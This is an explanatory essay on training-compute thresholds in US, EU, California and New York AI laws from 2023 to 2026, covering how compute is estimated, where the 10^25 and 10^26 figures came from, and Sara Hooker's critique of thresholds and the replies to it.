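# Training-compute thresholds in AI regulation, 2023 to 2025, and their critics

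## How training compute is counted and what the trend data showed

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law attaches duties, or a legal presumption, to an AI model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. US Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25. Above that threshold, it presumes that a general-purpose model, one able to perform a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost threshold of $100 million, but the governor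 vetoed it in 2024.

### Counting operations

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. People easily confuse the two. In September 2024, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the US threshold as 10^26 operations per second, while Tulane University's copy of the story has the corrected wording. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of the time, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so reaching 10^26 FLOP/s would take a hundred billion of them.

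There are two ways to estimate a model's training compute. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100, an older chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. In practice, every chip runs below its peak because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study with the same main title for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent of peak. Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number (8-bit arithmetic runs about twice as fast as 16-bit), so anyone applying the formula needs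 to know which format the developer chose.

The other method starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in every step, this gives

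training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient test because Meta published both inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of text for pre-training, the first and by far the largest training run. So:

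6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one. Erben and colleagues did a more detailed calculation that included the extra computation long texts require, and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. The hardware method also gives a plausible result. At 40 per cent utilisation, Meta's 16,384 H100s would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and most training runs of this class last two to four months.

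Llama is easier to assess than most models because few developers disclose this much, and outsiders often have to guess some of the inputs. Even then, according to earlier work cited by Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. There is no standard procedure for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler do not find this very troubling, since the compute used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year, so a factor of two is only six months of growth. That seems right for anyone studying the field as a whole, but the difference matters more to a developer whose model comes out at 0.8 × 10^25 by one method and 1.2 × 10^25 by the other, because only the second estimate is above the 10^25 threshold.

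### From compute to loss, capability and risk

Lawmakers care about the harm a model will do, but nobody can measure that harm before the model exists. They use training compute as a stand-in because more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

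The link from compute to loss is the firmest. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts data, so lower is better. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found that loss falls smoothly as compute rises, and they call such regularities scaling laws. A common form is

L ≈ L0 + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, L0 the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the avoidable loss that remains. But a law of this kind holds for a given training method and a sensible split of the compute between parameters and data. Meta deliberately departed from that split with its smaller Llama models, training them for much longer than the optimum because it wanted models that perform well for what they cost to run. A larger model could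 have reached a lower loss on the same training budget. Methods also improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months, so the same 10^25 operations buy more each year.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and skill at a particular task can follow a quite different pattern. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual progress until the whole answer is right. Pistillo and colleagues accept that this may be so but reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, as when people want to know whether a self-driving car crashes. On a few tasks larger models have even done worse than smaller ones, although on some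 of these, performance improved again with further scaling. Training data can also affect particular skills. When Meta ended the training of its 8-billion-parameter Llama with a small amount of material that included practice problems from a mathematics benchmark, the model's score on that benchmark rose by 24 per cent, but the same treatment had almost no effect on the 405-billion-parameter model.

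Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people are willing and able to misuse it, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. Greater capability may both lower and raise risk. A more capable model is in some respects more reliable and harder to trick, but people trust it with more, so each failure does more harm. Heim and Koessler think it is currently impossible to say which effect is larger. The main dispute in 2024 was whether training compute should trigger legal duties when it is such a loose proxy for risk.

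### The trend data available in 2023

Anyone choosing a threshold in 2023 could consult data on the compute used to train earlier AI models. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled the training compute of 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. Several of these researchers later founded Epoch AI, a research organisation that has kept extending the data. Because developers seldom publish their compute, many of the entries are outside estimates based on parameters and training data where a paper gives them, and otherwise on chips and training time.

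Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. After that it doubled about every six months, the source of the "fourfold a year" figure in later policy papers. The largest systems, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, formed a separate group that used about a hundred times as much compute as the rest. Compute in this group grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months, but Sevilla and colleagues had data on fewer than twenty such systems and acknowledged that the slowdown might be noise.

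Earlier estimates varied widely. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, used 15 systems to estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and concluded that growth had nearly stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. Later data supported rapid growth, and Pistillo and colleagues report that training compute for notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024.

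The two thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and these rates show how long training compute takes to grow that much. At fourfold annual growth, it takes log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months. At fivefold growth it takes 17 months, and at the ten-month doubling time of the largest systems, about 33. A legislator who raised the threshold tenfold was therefore exempting roughly the next year and a half to three years of frontier models.

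The trend does not reliably predict the training compute of any single model. The fitted line for the largest systems ended near 8 × 10^23 FLOP at the start of 2022. Even with fourfold growth a year, it would have reached only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above 10^25 FLOP.

That estimate places GPT-4 above the EU threshold, along with only a few other models. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler found one model available in the EU, Inflection-2 from the start-up Inflection AI, whose reported compute exceeded 10^25 operations. Estimates also put GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2.5 and perhaps a handful of others above that level, and Llama 3.1 405B joined them that month. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of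 that size would pass 10^25 operations in 37 days and need a full year to reach 10^26.

### Where the two numbers came from

Neither the executive order nor the AI Act explains its compute threshold, so the reasons have to be found in earlier proposals and officials' later statements.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, offers 10^26 FLOP only as an example of a compute threshold. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, described it in *Regulating the AI Frontier* as the main existing paper proposing frontier AI regulation. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a compute threshold is simple and objective, that developers can tell in advance whether a planned model will exceed it, and that anyone able to pay for that much compute can probably pay for compliance. But they make no definite recommendation, and they say that no rigorous method exists for predicting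 whether a planned model will be dangerous. They also thought that no broadly capable model to date seemed dangerous enough to need the rules, which would be a reason to set the threshold above all of them. In a footnote, they use Epoch's price data to estimate that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more.

Those are the two figures in SB 1047, but the match is only weak evidence of influence. The paper first appeared in July 2023, but this wording comes from a revision that November, after the executive order was issued. The literature is also the work of a small group of people. Lennart Heim is an author of the 2022 trend study, the 2024 defence of thresholds and the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, so their agreement is not really independent confirmation.

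In October 2023 Heim also co-wrote a proposal with Egan that is closer in logic to the European threshold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggested starting at the compute of the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Two months later EU negotiators settled on 10^25. At a Commission press briefing on the deal, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, an official said the figure was meant to capture the frontier models of the time and pointed to the scientific literature for support. The official would not say whether GPT-4 or Gemini exceeded it, but said that developers would have to work that out themselves and that the Commission could later raise or lower the figure. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*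 complained that this left it unclear whom the stricter rules were for.

That briefing is the closest source to a negotiator's account of the European threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds only that the threshold reflects "the state of the art". Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's own research centre, said only that the figure was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

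Even less is on record about why the American threshold was set at 10^26. Heim and Koessler say that the order's threshold was designed for future models, which fits the absence of any known model above it, but they cite no drafter. ABC News reported that the people behind the thresholds admitted the numbers were an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best existing systems from the next generation. The fullest defence by a legislator is from Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 1047. In a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he argued that 10^26 was a clear way to exempt models already known to "lack the ability to cause critical harm", since testers had checked the released ones for highly hazardous capabilities. This is a reason to set the threshold above existing models, but it supports 2 × 10^26 equally well.

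## The three legal tests and what became of them

A threshold's importance depends on the duties the law attaches to it. The executive order required only reports. SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to write a safety plan before training, and would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The duties in the EU AI Act fall between these, and only that Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt from them.

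### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The definition covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Nobody can apply this definition with confidence to a model that does not exist yet, and the order set compute thresholds to use until the Secretary defined technical conditions. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, which later drew separate criticism. Both thresholds counted integer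 as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching number formats.

A separate test applied to hardware. Anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained anything on it. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is about the peak of 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, the smallest qualifying cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models.

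Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. They also had to describe any safety measures they had taken, but section 4.2 did not oblige them to take any, so a company whose model did badly in the tests could comply by reporting the results. This may be why the section contains no procedure for contesting coverage. The Secretary could revise the figures after consulting other departments, without a vote in Congress.

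Commerce began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. That September it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148.

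### The EU AI Act

In the AI Act, training compute serves as evidence of something else. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. When the cumulative compute used for training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model has those capabilities. (What belongs in the cumulative total is a question the Commission took up in guidelines in 2025.)

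Article 55 requires the provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market, to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its hardware secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They go well beyond the American order because they require a provider to act on the serious risks it finds.

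The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. A company that commits to a run of 5 × 10^25 operations can work out in advance that it will pass the threshold, so its two weeks can start long before training ends. The provider may submit arguments with the notification that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them and the model keeps its classification. Article 52 gives no example of an argument that would work, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that few arguments should succeed.

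The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include compute, the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. But these articles don't require the developer of a model below 10^25 to report its compute, and the Commission has to notice such a model before it can designate it.

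A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal. Article 52 does not extend this right to a provider whose model passed 10^25 and whose arguments the Commission rejected. The omission is a little odd, since a model near the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which amends specified parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure, although Parliament or the Council can block it. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The figure in the text was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, after the EU's package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. There is now a separate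 debate about whether to raise it.

### SB 1047's joint test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models". A new model would have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer would have made its own reasonable estimate of the cost, excluding salaries and data.

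If p is the price of one operation, a model that uses C operations is covered when

C > 10^26 and C × p > $100 million

which is the same as saying that C must exceed 10^26 or $100 million ÷ p, whichever is larger. Which condition decides the matter depends entirely on the price. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At that price a model just over 10^26 is too cheap to be covered, and the real threshold is 100/70 × 10^26, or about 1.4 × 10^26.

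Cloud prices can give a different answer. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $1.80 an hour that comes to $125 million. Now $100 million buys only 8 × 10^25 operations, and a developer could spend up to $125 million without reaching the compute condition. The two conditions coincide at $1.44 an hour. Below that price, every further fall raises the threshold:

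| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Real threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | $125 million | 0.8 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.01 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.72 | $50 million | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| $0.36 | $25 million | 4.0 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^26 |

Utilisation matters as much as price. At $1.80 an hour and 60 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $83 million, and the real threshold becomes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If developers could use their own utilisation in the estimate, a more efficient developer could train a larger model without being covered.

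The rising threshold let the bill's supporters promise that it would never reach small companies. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* stressed that the requirements applied only to models costing over $100 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the compute figure every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. But according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the agency could not change the dollar figures, which would rise only with inflation. The agency could therefore exempt more models by raising the compute figure, but it could bring in hardly any by lowering it. For example, if compute cost $70 million per 10^26 operations and the agency cut the compute figure to 10^25, a model of that size would cost $7 million and still be exempt.

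Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, had its own test. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The cost condition would have made no difference for some time, because even at Heim and Koessler's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $21 million. That price would have to fall by more than half before the condition mattered. The test also applied only to models that were already covered. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was not covered, so a company could have fine-tuned it at any scale without meeting this test.

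The wording on lighter fine-tuning looks like a drafting error. The bill's duties extended to "derivatives" of a covered model, which included copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill left out a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few thousand dollars. The original developer would still have had to guard against unsafe modifications of its model, so the gap may have mattered less than it seems.

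### SB 1047's duties and the veto

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol with only limited redactions. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. For violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's training compute cost, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.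 For a model that only just qualified at $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The bill had no equivalent of the European rebuttal. A developer could assess its own costs, but once a model exceeded both thresholds, evidence that it was harmless would not have exempted it from the law and would only have made the duties easier to meet.

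Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its thresholds in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of where a system was used, whether it made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even "the most basic functions" of large systems. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he accepted that there was a problem to solve, and he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

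Wiener, the bill's author, called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. He told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause the harms covered by the bill, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier for them to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. His argument gives a reason to regulate large models but doesn't address small ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, attacked the other half of Newsom's case in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that if the law lets companies build dangerous systems and restricts only their use, nobody can enforce the restrictions on the users, let alone on the systems.

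Newsom's two complaints are in tension. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover more models, but his complaint about basic functions was that the bill already covered too much. One can hold both views by preferring rules on uses to rules on models, and according to Fortune (2024) he did call for a future bill aimed at high-risk settings. He named no small model in his message that was dangerous at the time. Still, he had found a real gap, because the European Commission can designate a worrying model below its threshold, and SB 1047 would have given no California official that power.

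### The American successors

Newsom had asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, to help design new guardrails. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The law again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations rather than targeting high-risk uses. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), replaces the training-cost condition with one based on the developer's revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable model) with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

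Revenue does not change with the price of chips, so the threshold no longer drifts upwards as it would have under SB 1047. The count also explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A developer that uses 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, though neither stage does alone.

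The duties are much lighter than those in SB 1047. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model on release, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. The bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks but, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out, prescribes no particular standard for these disclosures.

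SB 53 gives developers no way to rebut coverage, and no agency can change the figure. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, but the Legislature has to enact them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The Legislature also partly conceded Newsom's point about small models, accepting in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

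New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes an original test of more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. An amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the text with one modelled on California's, and it became law on 27 March 2026. The new text uses California's 10^26 figure, rule for counting later training and $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

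New York remains stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay towards its running costs. That office can add reporting requirements, and from 2028 it will recommend changes to the law every year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

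Federal policy no longer uses a compute threshold. *Executive Order 14409*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains no compute figure. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

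This comes closer to what Newsom had asked for, because officials test what a model can do, and a small model with strong hacking skills could qualify. But developers cannot use a secret benchmark to work out whether a planned model will be covered, and outsiders cannot check the result, so the process would do badly on the criteria in SB 53. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that the order itself did not define a covered frontier model, and warned that the voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The agencies had until 1 August to set up both the benchmark and the framework.

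## Hooker's critique and the replies to it

Sara Hooker had doubted before Newsom did that a model's size shows how dangerous it is. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024, made a longer and more technical case than his. Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language-model company Cohere. She called compute thresholds, as then implemented, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so fast, that nobody can know where to set a fixed threshold.

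Cohere had a stake in the debate because rules on models could apply to its own, and it made two of the efficient smaller models that Hooker praises, Command R and Aya 23. But Hooker also asked for comments from people who disagreed with her, and in her acknowledgements she thanks Heim and Anderljung, who had both argued for thresholds. Cohere's accompanying policy brief, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), is milder than the essay. It accepts that thresholds have some merit and that many of their supporters know compute is an imperfect proxy.

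### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by benchmark score. She took the best score submitted each day by a model with no more than 13 billion parameters. Within two years, the average of these daily bests rose from 38.59 to 77.15 per cent. Meanwhile, more and more of the larger models on the leaderboard scored below the best small one. She attributes the small models' improvement to cleaner training data, better fine-tuning and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

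Her plots measure size in parameters, but the laws count operations, and a small model that reads a great deal of text can use more compute than a large one that reads little. Her most striking example is Llama-3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024 and which she says easily outperforms Falcon 180B, released in September 2023. Their developers reported training them on about 15 trillion and 3.5 trillion tokens respectively, so the usual formula gives:

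Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute, and it is seven months older. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, seven months account for a factor of about 1.7. The remaining factor of three presumably reflects differences between the developers, such as the quality of their data. The example shows that the same compute produces more capable models each year, and that some developers get more from it than others. It does not show that compute and capability are unrelated. Both models were also well below 10^25, so the laws would have treated them alike.

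In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. But compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation across the whole sample. Even within one company, some models used compute more than 40 times as efficiently as others, a wider gap than the tenfold one between the European and American thresholds.

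At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute most of a model's performance to compute. The share is 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest part of their sample, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the best in the latest part. These figures break down the scores of individual models, so they are not directly comparable with the 32 per cent. Still, they fit the defenders' claim that the most capable models are those trained with the most compute. A regulator can use compute to find frontier models, but cannot infer that a model is weak because it was trained with little compute.

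Hooker has maintained her position in a later essay, *On the slow death of scaling*. MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* discusses the essay and describes her as the former head of Cohere Labs. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarizes it and again lists Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon among the main points.

Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, answer the small-model argument without relying on the strength of the correlation. Better algorithms eventually bring a capability within reach of smaller developers, but if the largest models acquire it first, responsible developers have time to study it and prepare defences before it spreads. This works only if someone tests the large models and shares the findings. The approach also provides no way to control the small models once they have caught up.

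### Predicting dangerous abilities

Scaling laws predict loss, but a legislator needs to know at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. Hooker argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting this. Many published scaling laws rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires training a whole model. Skill at writing code has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have been erratic. Forecasts also get worse the further they extrapolate. A developer planning its next training run needs to extrapolate only a little, but a law may stay in force for years, so its drafters have to look several orders of magnitude ahead.

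Heim and Koessler accept much of this critique. They reply that regulators put duties on large models as a precaution, because those models might be dangerous. If abilities can appear without warning, that is a reason to examine the largest models closely. Pistillo and colleagues add that some abilities may show up only after fine-tuning or better prompting, so a developer can release a model without fully knowing what it can do.

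However, it would be hard to justify 10^26 over 3 × 10^25 on these grounds, so Hooker's complaint about the choice of number is still valid. How much that matters depends on what the threshold triggers. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold and the developer has to file a report and run some tests, the burden is fairly small. It is much larger if the law also requires safeguards that the model doesn't need.

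### What counts as an operation

Hooker also argues that the laws don't specify in enough detail how to count compute, and that developers will exploit the gaps. For example, she asks whether regulators should count the compute of all the specialised parts (experts) of a mixture-of-experts model or only of those active at a given moment, and recommends counting them all. But a total of the operations performed during training already includes the work done on each expert, because different tokens go to different experts.

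Ensembles are a more serious problem. A developer could train four models with 3 × 10^25 operations each and combine their answers. The ensemble would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total and may well outperform any one of the models, but the American order applied to "any model" above 10^26, so it would not have covered any of the four. The same difficulty arises when one model's output becomes another's input, or when several AI agents work together. Heim and Koessler concede that there is no common distinction between a model and a system, and ask regulators to provide one.

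Number formats create another gap. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained with integers could argue that its operations don't count. Hooker and her critics agree on this problem, and Heim and Koessler would have the Act say simply "operations". The executive order counted both integer and floating-point operations, but Hooker objects that it gave them equal weight, even though less precise arithmetic usually produces a weaker model.

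She also doubts that anyone could trace all the compute when many participants train a model on their own machines. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds published the month after Newsom's veto, considers secret training of this kind very unlikely, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a lot to lose by lying to the government about it. That seems right about deliberate concealment, but an honest developer with an ensemble still doesn't know which compute to count. Most of these problems call for better drafting, and Hooker recommends standard technical definitions for as long as governments use FLOP.

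### The biological threshold

Hooker's criticism is strongest on the executive order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. She cites an estimate that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded it about sixfold, and says that many other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. She sees no sign that these models are decidedly riskier than earlier ones. Nobody had shown that they were safe either, but there was no evidence that the threshold marked the point at which risk increases, if that was its purpose.

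The word "primarily" also made the rule easy to avoid. A developer could keep biological sequences below half of the training data and so raise the threshold for its model a thousandfold, to 10^26. Hooker names two models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that can work with biological sequences although such data did not make up most of their training.

The defenders have little to say against this. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. They distinguish language models trained on a lot of biological data, for which a threshold might work, from specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins. Researchers have not established reliable scaling laws for these tools, and data quality matters much more. The tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to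 cover them would cover a great many developers. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

Pistillo and colleagues use one case to show how little compute may be necessary. Researchers took MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, and had it look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Pistillo and colleagues accept that some fields may require too little compute for a threshold to be practical. Lawmakers therefore can't simply set a lower threshold for each dangerous field, but this doesn't undermine a threshold for general-purpose models, where the scaling evidence is much better.

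### Harms from models already in use

When Hooker wrote, the thresholds covered hardly any existing models. She pointed out that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to leak more of their training data, and that both problems occur far below either threshold. Governments were short of technical staff, and she feared they would devote their limited expertise to hypothetical future models. Cohere made the same complaint about companies' safety teams.

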